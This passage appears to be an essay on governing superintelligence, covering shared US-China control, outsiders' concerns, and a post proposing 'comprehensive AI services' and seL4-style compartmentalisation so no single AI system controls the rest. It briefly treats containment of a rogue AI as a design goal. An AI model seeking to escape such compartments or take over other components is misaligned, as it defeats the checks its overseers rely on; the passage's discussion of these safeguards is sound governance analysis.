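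Countries outside the project might see little difference between a joint monopoly and a single ruler. If the United States and China shared control of superintelligence, India and the European Union would face one authority they could neither outvote nor resist. Admitting more members would address this complaint but slow decisions. The founders could instead guarantee outsiders a share of the benefits, though outsiders would need some way to enforce it.

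*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also discusses ways to divide power among AI systems. "Comprehensive AI services" would use many systems that each do a limited task, instead of one general agent. Together they could do most of what a superintelligence could, including research on better AI, without any one of them controlling the rest.

The post also describes seL4, the core of a secure operating system, which gives each component only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over one component can't automatically take over the others. A lone government could use either approach to reduce the danger from a single fault, and so could rival governments. But whoever has authority over all the parts could still direct them towards one goal, so these designs protect better against a rogue AI system than against a tyrant.
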